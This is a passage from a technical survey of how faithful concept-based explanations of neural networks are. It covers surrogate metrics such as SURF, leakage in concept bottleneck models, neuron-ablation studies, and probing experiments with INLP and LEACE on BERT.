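Kumar and Ahuja used random concepts to test the scores. They first put earlier measures into a common framework, in which an explanation consists of concept values and importance scores, a *surrogate* computes the model's output from them, and a metric compares the result with the real output. Most deletion tests fit this framework with the original model as the surrogate. They differ in what they delete from (pixels, weights or concept values), how they delete and what they measure. The seven methods they reviewed used eight different measures, and nobody had compared the measures with each other.

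Two of the seven methods used no deletion. Yeh and colleagues trained a decoder for their completeness score, and ICE, a method based on non-negative matrix factorisation, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of concept vectors. Kumar and Ahuja have three objections to these surrogates:

- Both are too complex. The surrogate represents the calculation a person would have to do to get from the explanation to the output, so a complicated one means that the explanation was not really understandable.
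- Both ignore the importance scores, so wrong ones cost nothing.
- Both check only one class per image, the correct or the predicted one.

Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), copies the form of a network's final layer. That layer multiplies the activation by a weight vector for each class, which amounts to measuring the activation along one direction and multiplying by the vector's length. SURF puts the discovered concepts in place of that direction and their importance scores in place of the length:

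ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖuᵢₖ,

where uᵢₖ is the amount of concept k for class i and αᵢₖ is its importance. Nothing in this formula needs training.

SURF compares ŷ with the real output using the average absolute error of the logits over all classes and the *misplaced probability*. The misplaced probability is ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|, where p and p̂ are the class probabilities from the model and the surrogate. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the top class is the same but 0.3 of the probability is misplaced. Kumar and Ahuja report both measures because the probabilities depend mostly on the top few classes, while the average logit error weights every class equally and has no natural scale.

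### Scores should fall as concepts become random

Kumar and Ahuja then checked each measure on the 101-class ResNet-50 that they also used to test MCD. They began with a perfect explanation, in which each class's only concept is its own weight vector. Next they replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and finally the concepts with random directions as well. A good measure's score should get worse at each step. The table shows how often the surrogate's top class matched the model's, followed by the misplaced probability.

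| Concepts | Importance scores | Yeh and colleagues' decoder | ICE's reconstruction | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights | Correct | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0 |
| Class weights | Random | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0 | 97.5%, 0.862 |
| Random | Random | 97.6%, 0.125 | 3.3%, 0.882 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

The decoder did far better with random concepts than with perfect ones. It probably reached 97.6% with random concepts because images of one class have similar activations, and therefore similar scores along a random direction, so the decoder can learn which scores go with which class.

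The 9.0% is odder and looks like a failure of training. In this test, the decoder receives one number for each class, rebuilds an activation from it and multiplies the result by that class's weights. When the concept is the weight vector, that number times the vector's length is already the logit, apart from a constant. The layer has far more dimensions than there are classes, so there is almost certainly a vector z whose dot product with each class's weight vector equals that weight vector's length. A decoder that multiplied each number by z would be perfect, and this would take only 2 of its 500 hidden units. So the test is good evidence that a high decoding score doesn't require meaningful concepts, but not that perfect concepts must score badly. A second version of the decoder, trained to minimise the logit error, matched the top class about 6% of the time in all three settings.

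ICE's reconstruction fails the check only because it ignores importance scores, which is acceptable for judging the concepts alone. SURF passes partly by design, because its surrogate has the same form as the final layer and so must be perfect when the concepts are that layer's own weights. SURF's misplaced probability is also nearly the same for correct directions with random importance scores (0.862) as for wholly random explanations (0.883).

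### The benchmark of discovery methods

Kumar and Ahuja used SURF to compare seven discovery methods on the same ResNet-50. They used each method to find five concepts per class on training images, then scored the explanations on test images. CDISCO is Graziani and colleagues' method. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) had 505 concepts shared by all classes, with five active at a time.

| Method | Average logit error | Misplaced probability | Same top class |
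|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP (Yeh and colleagues) | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| Random concepts, one per class | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the SAE misplaced about a fifth of the probability. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP did no better on this measure than the random concepts from the earlier check, although CRAFT usually got the top class right.

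The SAE also misplaced the least probability on two other image classifiers, but on one of them, VGG11, every method misplaced more than half of it. On a network that predicts attributes of faces, MCD did best, and three of the six methods tested were no better than guessing. On a network that estimates age, the SAE's surrogate differed from the network by 3.7 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6.

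Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as they found more concepts, and both levelled off. HU-MCD did better than MCD with few concepts but worse with many, which qualifies HU-MCD's lead in its own deletion tests.

Part of the error comes from using the methods for something most of them were not built to do. MCD and four of the other methods find a class's concepts using only that class's images, so the concepts may reveal little about its logit on other images. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know what supports the predicted class.

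The result of SURF's formula also depends on the units of the importance scores. In the running example, the amounts of c1, c2 and grass are 2, 1 and 5, and the output is 6. If each importance score is the output per unit of the concept (2, 2 and 0), the formula gives exactly 6. With TCAV scores (1, 1 and 0) it gives 3, and with Sobol indices (0.8, 0.2 and 0) it gives 1.8, although the concepts are the same and grass correctly scores zero each time. ICE uses TCAV scores and CRAFT uses Sobol indices, while Kumar and Ahuja calculated MCD's importance scores from the final layer's weights. Some of MCD's lead over ICE and CRAFT may therefore come from the units. Fitting one scaling factor per method would have made the comparison fairer.

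SURF also works only at the final layer, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge, because the output is not a linear function of earlier activations.

### Matching outputs without predicting effects

Kumar and Ahuja leave deletion tests out of their benchmark because, as they objected earlier, deleting a concept can disturb other concepts and produce activations unlike those the network normally has. Averaging over realistic replacements would be more accurate, but they note that this requires a good model of the data and a lot of computation.

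A surrogate avoids both problems because it never changes the input. But like the completeness decoder, it can match every output and still mispredict the effect of changing a concept. Suppose every zebra picture has the activation 2c1 + 1c2 + 5c3 and an output of 6, and every other picture contains none of the three concepts and has an output of 0. A surrogate that uses only grass (c3), with an importance of 1.2, gives 5 × 1.2 = 6 for zebras and 0 for the rest. SURF's error is zero, but removing grass from a zebra's activation would leave the network's output at 6, not lower it to 0 as the surrogate predicts.

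Whether SURF rewards this mistake depends on how a method obtains its importance scores. A method that calculates them from the weights would give grass zero, while one that fits them to the outputs would give it 1.2. Deletion would expose the mistake immediately, so an intervention is still necessary even when the SURF error is low. Comparing a method's predictions with the effects of realistic edits to the input avoids both artificial deletions and a surrogate's dependence on correlations.

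### Restaurant reviews with known effects

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) collected such edits for text. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing only what each edit said about the food, the service, the ambiance or the noise. For instance, a complaint about the lobster might become praise. This produced 15,089 texts, each labeled by five other people. In 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

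The true effect of an edit on a model is its output for the edited review minus its output for the original. Abraham and colleagues trained four kinds of language model, including BERT, to predict the star rating. Changing the food from negative to positive raised BERT's prediction by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in human ratings. Changing the noise in the same way raised BERT's prediction by 0.75 stars and human ratings by 0.72.

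They also calculated the completeness score of the four aspects, using one direction per aspect and a decoder with 500 hidden units. The score was above 0.9 for every model, so by that measure the four aspects account for nearly everything the models do.

Several explanation methods then estimated the effect of each edit. The table gives the average cosine distance between the estimated and true changes in the five class probabilities. This distance is 0 if the two changes point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite.

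| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Substitute review | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

ConceptSHAP and TCAV were no better than guessing. The last row is a simple baseline that uses only the model's outputs. It finds another real review with the aspects that the edited review should have, and takes the difference between the model's outputs for that review and the original. It also estimated the size of the effects best, with an error of 0.44 for BERT, compared with 0.56 for ConceptSHAP and 0.78 for TCAV.

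The comparison puts ConceptSHAP and TCAV at a disadvantage because, unlike the baseline, neither used information about whether an edit would make an aspect positive, negative or absent. A method that gives the same answer for opposite edits will be right about one and wrong about the other, so its score will average about 1. Abraham and colleagues also had to adapt both methods, which normally measure a concept's importance across a dataset instead of its effect on a single text.

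The erasure method INLP also had no information about the direction of the edit, but it did as well as the baseline on BERT and RoBERTa. Like ConceptSHAP, it used linear directions learned from the aspect labels, so such directions can be useful for estimating effects if one intervenes on them. But INLP failed on GPT-2, where the completeness score was just as reassuring.

### When concept scores carry more than their names suggest

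A completeness score can also be high because of *leakage*, which means that the concept scores contain extra information. Suppose grass appears in half of the zebra pictures and half of the horse pictures, so its presence gives no information about the animal. Suppose also that the grass score is 0.9 for zebras on grass, 0.8 for horses on grass, 0.2 for zebras without grass and 0.1 for horses without grass. A threshold of 0.5 then always correctly separates pictures with grass from those without it, but a decoder can also identify the animal from the exact score.

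They have studied it mainly in *concept bottleneck models*, which predict a list of human-labelled concepts and then predict the class from those concept scores. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage for each concept as

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉ is the model's concept score, c is the true label of the concept and y is the class. H(y) is the uncertainty about the class, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about the other. In the grass example with equally common animals, H(y) is 1 bit, I(c; y) is 0 and I(ĉ; y) is 1 bit, so leakage has its highest possible value, 1.

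A model can have perfect accuracy despite leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottleneck models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, and both predicted every concept and every class correctly. When they replaced the concept scores with the true concept labels, one model did as well as a classifier trained on those labels, but the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower. Its final stage relied on details of the scores that the labels don't contain. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage measure and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

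Discovered concepts have no true labels, so measuring leakage this way requires labelling some images by hand. A rough substitute is to round each concept score to "present" or "absent" and recalculate the completeness score. A large drop would mean that the decoder needed more information than whether the named concepts were present, although some of that information could be legitimate, such as how much grass there is.

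*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. In one experiment, models had to recognise bird species with only 22 labelled concepts. A model without leakage reached 48% accuracy, while one with 500 additional unlabelled values reached 73% and predicted the 22 concepts almost as well.

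The leaky model still responded properly when someone corrected its concepts, because its training penalised wrong answers after corrections. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species were the same as in the model without leakage. Two non-leaky models trained from different random starts overlapped about as much. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that, without such training, some leaky models hardly respond to corrections.

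This is a good defence of leakage as a way to build accurate models, but it doesn't show that the concepts are complete. The additional 25 percentage points of accuracy come from information that the 22 named concepts don't contain, so an explanation in terms of those concepts would leave that information out.

Even when the concepts contain all the relevant information, the model may get that information from something other than the concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives an example in which a linear final layer receives some concepts and one unlabelled value. The layer gives every concept a weight of zero and uses only the unlabelled value, which contains only information that is also in the concepts. A completeness score based on mutual information is then 1, although the concepts have no effect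 on the prediction.

To detect this, Debot and Marra replace the unlabelled values with ones that don't depend on the input, and count how often the prediction stays the same. When they trained models only for accuracy, the predictions often changed, even on a task where the concepts alone were sufficient. Models can therefore use unlabelled values they don't need, and a score based only on the information in the concepts can't detect this.

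### Data with planted concepts

Some researchers build datasets with patterns of known importance, as in the test with 15 shapes. One family of such tests grew out of ECLAD, a method for discovering concepts. ECLAD describes each pixel by its activations in several layers and clusters these descriptions with k-means, so it can show exactly where in an image a concept occurs. *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method for factory images.

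Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2025), in *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts*, extended the method to signals that vary over time, such as sensor readings, and tested it as follows:

1. Define some patterns and decide which of them determine the class.
2. Generate signals that contain the patterns, and record where each one occurs.
3. Train several networks on the signals and extract concepts from each.
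4. Match each concept to the planted pattern whose positions it fits best.
5. Score how closely the positions match, and whether the concepts that match important patterns get higher importance scores than the rest.

The importance score comes from the gradient of the output with respect to the part of the signal that the concept covers. The measure of importance in step 5 is the average score of the matching concepts minus the average score of the others, divided by the largest score.

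A concept can closely match a recognisable pattern and still get a misleading importance score. *CENDRe* (2026) compares a new method with ECLAD-ts and an older method on nine synthetic datasets. ECLAD-ts matched the positions of the planted patterns best on all nine, with an average score of 0.74, but it had the lowest average for importance, 0.56. The version of the new method that was best at importance on all nine datasets, with an average of 0.86, matched the positions less closely than ECLAD-ts did.

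The planted importance is a property of the data, however, and a network may not use every pattern that could help it. If one class always contains a square wave and the other a triangle wave, a network can detect only the square wave and assign every signal without one to the second class. A method that gave the triangle wave no importance would be right about the network but would get a lower score. Holzapfel and colleagues recognise this, and argue that a network with N classes and one pattern for each must use at least N − 1 of the patterns. The test with 15 shapes mostly avoided the problem, because no shape could substitute for another. With synthetic data, one can also measure a pattern's importance to a particular network by generating each signal again without the pattern and comparing the network's outputs.

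### Controls for a completeness score

The most useful control is the score of random concepts under the same procedure. If random directions score 0.90, a score of 0.97 is less impressive than it sounds. One can rescale it as

(η − η_random) / (1 − η_random),

which gives 0.7 here.

As with the weight-based score, the random concepts should have the same total number of dimensions as the discovered ones and ideally come from the directions in which activations vary. They should also go through the same thresholds and cover the same number of image patches or stretches of text. For a sparse autoencoder, the equivalent is an autoencoder with random feature directions.

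The result also depends on the decoder. Makonnen and colleagues estimated leakage with three kinds of classifier on simulated data and found that some tracked the true amount much more consistently than others. A few estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be. It therefore makes sense to report the completeness score for a linear decoder and for several larger ones. If only the largest reaches a high score, the decoder is probably computing much of the answer itself. One should also give each decoder the model's own logits as input, from which it should reproduce nearly every prediction. If it doesn't, as happened in Kumar and Ahuja's test with perfect concepts, its low scores for other concepts are weak evidence that those concepts are incomplete.

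Finally, the score should come from inputs that were not used to find the concepts, train the decoder or choose its settings. A decoder with hundreds of hidden units can memorise a small dataset from random scores as easily as from meaningful ones. Inputs from the same source, such as frames of one video or edited versions of one review, should all go into the same split. Abraham and colleagues grouped their reviews this way.

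## Evidence from neurons and probed properties

To find out how often coherent concepts have little effect, researchers have to measure both coherence and effect for many concepts in the same network. They first did this for single neurons. A neuron is one coordinate of the activation or, in a convolutional network, one channel across the whole image, so it is the simplest kind of concept direction. Researchers later did the same for properties that a probe can read from a layer, such as a word's part of speech.

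### Neurons that respond to one class

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, scored each neuron by its *class selectivity*,

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. The score is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. They then set each neuron to zero and measured how much the network's test error (its loss) rose.

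In a small network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective neurons had almost no effect. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective neurons was no more harmful than removing unselective ones.

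Class selectivity is only a rough substitute for coherence. A neuron that responds to grass may be easy to recognise but have a low selectivity score, because grass appears with many kinds of animal. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features like this. They also judged a neuron's importance by how much removing it affected the loss over all classes, so a neuron that helps with only one class looks unimportant.

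Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how much removing a neuron lowers accuracy on each class separately. One of their examples is a neuron that responds to beds, in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, losing 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points.

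For more than half of the neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1%. Removing a more selective neuron lowered overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more. Neurons that closely matched a labelled visual concept showed the same pattern less strongly.

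Even if a neuron has no special role, the largest of its 365 accuracy drops will usually be above zero. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer's coordinates at random and removing the resulting directions one at a time. Removing a random direction reduced accuracy on its worst-hit class less than removing a real neuron did.

The concepts that a neuron matched predicted its effect moderately well. A classifier that used only these matches correctly predicted which class would be harmed most for 39% of the neurons in networks it had not been trained on, far more than it would have by guessing among 365 classes.

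### Removing many neurons at once

Removing neurons in groups has larger effects. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the neuron whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28% after five removals and more than 40% after ten, while removing random neurons made almost no difference.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran a similar test on VGG-16, also trained on images of places. They ranked the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer by how much each mattered to a class on the training images, then tested the ranking on other images. The four most important neurons for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

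| Neurons removed | Telling ski resorts from other places | Naming the right place out of 365 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| *Guessing* | *50%* | *0.27%* |

The results were similar for the other classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important neurons reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6%.

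Because Bau and colleagues chose these neurons for their effect, the table can't show how many recognisable neurons have little effect. They also compared each neuron's most active regions with 1,825 labelled concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. Neurons that ranked among the four most important for many classes matched a concept better than neurons that were important to one class or none. This is direct evidence that coherence and effect can be correlated. But some of the correlation may come from large, common things such as trees, which are useful for many classes and probably easier to match.

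Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found that the relationship between a neuron's selectivity and its importance can change direction depending on whether one compares neurons within a layer or across layers. They trained fully connected networks on three small image datasets and removed neurons in order of selectivity. Selectivity was a poor guide to importance across a whole network, but within a single layer the more selective neurons mattered more, at least in networks with the common ReLU activation function.

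A neuron's selectivity and its importance can be positively related within each layer but negatively related across the whole network, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. Suppose two neurons in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points respectively. Two neurons in a late layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. The more selective neuron matters more in each layer, but the rank correlation across all four is −0.6. In the networks that Morcos and colleagues studied, selectivity also rose with depth and removals did more damage in early layers. But the paradox can't explain their whole result, because they also calculated the correlation within each layer and did not find a positive relationship.

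Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively to allow for redundancy, since several neurons may carry similar information. Redundancy could explain why many selective neurons seemed unimportant in tests that removed one neuron at a time.

### Training a network to have fewer selective neurons

One way around redundancy is to stop the network from learning selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, added a term to the training objective:

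loss = usual loss − α × (average selectivity of the neurons).

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

In a ResNet18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, penalizing selectivity lowered its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2% accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20, almost to zero. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

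Redundant neurons can't explain these results, because the penalty applied to all the neurons. But the network could have moved the information into directions that combine several neurons. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective combinations, and found that these generally became less selective too. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the penalty hardly changed the combinations' selectivity. Concept discovery often uses late layers, where a method that looks for directions might still have found class-selective concepts.

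The experiment shows that a network can do the task without many selective neurons, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has, since two networks can solve the same task in different ways.

If selective neurons are mostly unnecessary, it is odd that networks learn them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) suggest that many are left over from the start of training. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell in the early and middle parts of the network but stayed high in the last part.

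They penalised selectivity in the early and middle parts of the network, starting at different times in training. A penalty from the beginning of training clearly reduced the final accuracy, but one that started after the first epoch had little effect. In the trained network, removing the most selective neurons first did less damage than removing neurons in random order, except in the last part of the network, where it did more.

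Ranadive and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively, so redundancy between individual neurons is a weaker explanation for their result than it would be in tests that remove one neuron at a time. Each part of the network contains several layers, so Simpson's paradox could still have some influence. It probably isn't the main explanation, because the result also held in a part whose layers were about equally selective. So a neuron can have a clear preference because it was useful early in training, even if the finished network hardly needs it.

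### Written descriptions of neurons

Describing a neuron in words measures its coherence more directly than class selectivity does. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then correlating the predictions with the real ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

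They first checked whether the neurons were active when the descriptions predicted. For each description, they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether these words fit the description.

Only 64% of the words that fit a neuron's description activated the neuron, and only 50% of the words that activated a neuron fit its description. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. These error rates depend partly on counting any activation above zero, and the descriptions might do better if only strong activations counted.

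Descriptions can get high scores despite such errors because the scoring used only ten text excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000" but its description says "the years 2000 and 2001". Few random excerpts contain "2001", so the mistake would rarely lower the score.

Huang and colleagues then used interchanges to test whether the neurons carried the described concepts. They chose four common kinds of concept (numbers, verbs, times and places) and tasks that depended on them, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. In each layer, they interchanged the neurons whose descriptions best matched the concept and counted how often the output changed as expected. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of random neurons, and with the neurons whose activations best tracked the concept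 in the test inputs.

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by description did no better than random ones. Neurons described as responding to numbers did somewhat better than random, but much worse than neurons chosen by their activations. Huang and colleagues found no task on which replacing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

Redundancy is a good explanation for why replacing single neurons failed to change the output. Replacing all the neurons in the first layer had a strong effect, and the 20% that best tracked the concept accounted for about 80% of that effect. In later layers, replacing neurons had an effect only when it covered several consecutive layers. The test also counts only outputs that change completely, so it would miss a neuron that made the expected answer slightly more likely.

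Groups of neurons chosen by activation had a much larger effect than groups of the same size chosen by description, so the descriptions often failed to identify the neurons that carried the concept. Redundancy doesn't explain this difference. Much of the failure may come from inaccurate descriptions, so the result is weaker evidence that neurons with *accurate* descriptions have no effect.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn that a striking picture of what activates a neuron encourages people to assume that the neuron is responsible for a specific part of the network's behaviour. They argue that researchers should turn this assumption into a hypothesis that an experiment could refute.

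### Properties that a probe can read

Probing starts from labels, such as "noun" or "verb", so it avoids the problem of vague descriptions. The measure of clarity is how accurately a probe can read the property, which is not quite the same as coherence. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) compared this accuracy with the effect of removing the property from BERT.

"Amnesic Probing" studied six properties in BERT's last layer. It removed each one with INLP, stopping when a newly trained probe did hardly better than always giving the most common answer. It then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. BERT's accuracy before any removal was high, at 94%, because the word was visible in the input in this version of the test.

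| Property | Probe accuracy | Always giving the most common answer | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
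| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues report a rank correlation of about 0.09 between probe accuracy and effect, with a p-value of 0.87. They conclude that a property's probe accuracy doesn't show how important the property is to the task.

The correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word accuracy is poor evidence for this. With only six properties, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The raw probe accuracies are also hard to compare. The probe for names has the highest accuracy, but it beats always guessing the most common answer by only 7 points, while the probe for detailed part of speech beats it by 76. Ranking the properties by this improvement instead gives a rank correlation of 0.77 with the drop in word accuracy. The drops also follow the same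 order as the number of directions INLP removed, so some of the differences between properties may only reflect how much of the activation INLP destroyed.

Phrase boundaries are better evidence that a model can contain information it doesn't use. A probe could identify them far more accurately than chance, yet removing this information slightly improved the model's word-prediction accuracy. Redundancy is a less convincing explanation here than for single neurons, because INLP removes directions until linear probes fail. The edit is also at the last layer, so no later layers can compensate.

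BERT may still use phrase boundaries before its last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases start or end lowered accuracy by 0.8 or 1.5 points, a little more than removing random directions did. With the word hidden, removal also had its largest effect in the middle layers. The boundaries may then remain in the last layer, where they are easy to read but no longer needed.

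### When removing the answer changes nothing

In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tried the same method on a task where they knew which properties should matter. A model reads two sentences that differ in one term and decides whether the first implies the second. "She bought a rose" implies "She bought a flower", but "She didn't buy a rose" doesn't imply "She didn't buy a flower". The right answer depends on exactly two properties: how the two terms are related, and whether the rest of the sentence allows a more general or a more specific replacement.

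They applied INLP to the activation passed to the model's final classifier. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for two versions of the language model RoBERTa that normally answer about 80% of these questions correctly.

| Property removed | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the terms | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Type of sentence | −0.1 | 0 |
| Both together | +0.3 | −1.7 |
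| The correct answer itself | −1.6 | −16.5 |

By the usual reasoning, the first model uses neither property, but removing the correct answer from its activations also had almost no effect, which suggests that the removal failed. After the removal, a new probe could recover the answer only 41% of the time, yet the model's own classifier still got 78% right from the same activations. The activations therefore still contained information about the answer that the probes had missed.

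This result is a warning about the whole method, because a failed probe doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the activation contains many copies of the information and that INLP removed too few directions. They also ran the opposite test, keeping only a few directions and removing the rest. Keeping as few as three random directions sometimes matched the model's normal accuracy, which fits their explanation. Keeping the directions the probes had found for both properties together raised accuracy faster and more consistently than keeping random ones. Keeping those found for the type of sentence alone had no clear advantage over random ones.

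The same problem could affect the phrase-boundary result, since INLP removed only 22 and 36 directions there. Another result from Elazar and colleagues makes this less likely. Removing the distinction between determiners (words such as "the") and all other words lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words from 57% to 51%, so removing a two-way distinction can have a clear effect in BERT. However, INLP may have removed more directions in that test.

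### More precise removal

INLP can also remove too much. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated three of the BERT tests in 2025, they compared INLP with LEACE and *mean projection*. For each class of word, mean projection removes the direction that runs from the average activation of all other words to the average activation of that class. LEACE and mean projection needed only 12 to 45 directions, whereas INLP had needed hundreds.

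| Property removed | INLP, original test | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 7.1% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 12.3% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Basic part of speech | 61.9% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

The figures are BERT's word accuracy after the removal, compared with 94.1% before. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at 93.7% or higher, so all three properties seem to affect the output, but much less than INLP had suggested. With LEACE, removing dependency lowered accuracy by 7 points, compared with 23 for detailed part of speech, although dependency had seemed to matter most.

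Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the edited model the correct labels for the missing property and retrained its output step. Accuracy returned to about 97% with both precise methods. With INLP, it reached only 87% for dependency, which suggests that INLP had removed other useful information.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the tests on names or phrase boundaries, partly because they lacked the data. Removing phrase boundaries more precisely would probably not have a large effect, since even removal with INLP, which tends to do more damage, had no large effect at the last layer when the word was visible.

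### Concepts a model never learned to use

A probe is easier to interpret when researchers control what the model could have learned. *ICON decomposition* (2026) did this with VGG-16 networks that classify pictures of skin lesions. The researchers added an artificial microscope lens to some of the pictures. One network's training pictures never included the lens, so it can't have learned to use the lens as a sign of melanoma. For other networks, the lens appeared on up to 90% of the melanoma pictures, and these networks learned to rely on it.

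The researchers then examined the first network using pictures in which the lens often appeared with melanoma. The importance a linear probe gave to the lens rose as this correlation strengthened, reaching 12% of the total across 18 artefacts and diagnoses. Concept activation vectors also gave the lens a substantial share. The network had not changed, so the rise in the probe's score came from the test pictures rather than from anything the network had learned.

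The researchers' method, ICON, estimates how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. Its estimate for the lens was less than 1% in the last two layers. In the first network, the lens was present in the early layers but had largely disappeared four layers before the output. In a network trained with the lens on 40% of the melanoma pictures, it remained important through to the output.

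Redundancy can't explain the probe's false positive, because the test doesn't depend on removing anything. The design also rules out a learned shortcut, but an object absent from the training data can still affect the network's output, for example if a dark ring around the picture happens to lower one of its scores.

ICON also does not test causal use, because an unused concept, such as grass in the running example, would lose its share only at the output. Comparing layers helps reveal this, but removing the concept is the more direct test.

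## Evidence from sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder can return tens of thousands of features for one layer, and many of them are easy to describe, so researchers can test far more concepts this way than with neurons or probed properties. Most tests remove a feature or steer with it, but researchers count very different results as an effect, from a changed prediction to a higher probability for one word.

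### Recognisable parts of aircraft

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, removed recognisable features from an image classifier that tells 70 families of aircraft apart with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on the classifier's last feature stage, which produces a 7 × 7 grid of activations, and picked eight features with a clear dominant theme, such as landing gear, cockpits, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. Sharma tested each feature on the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly.

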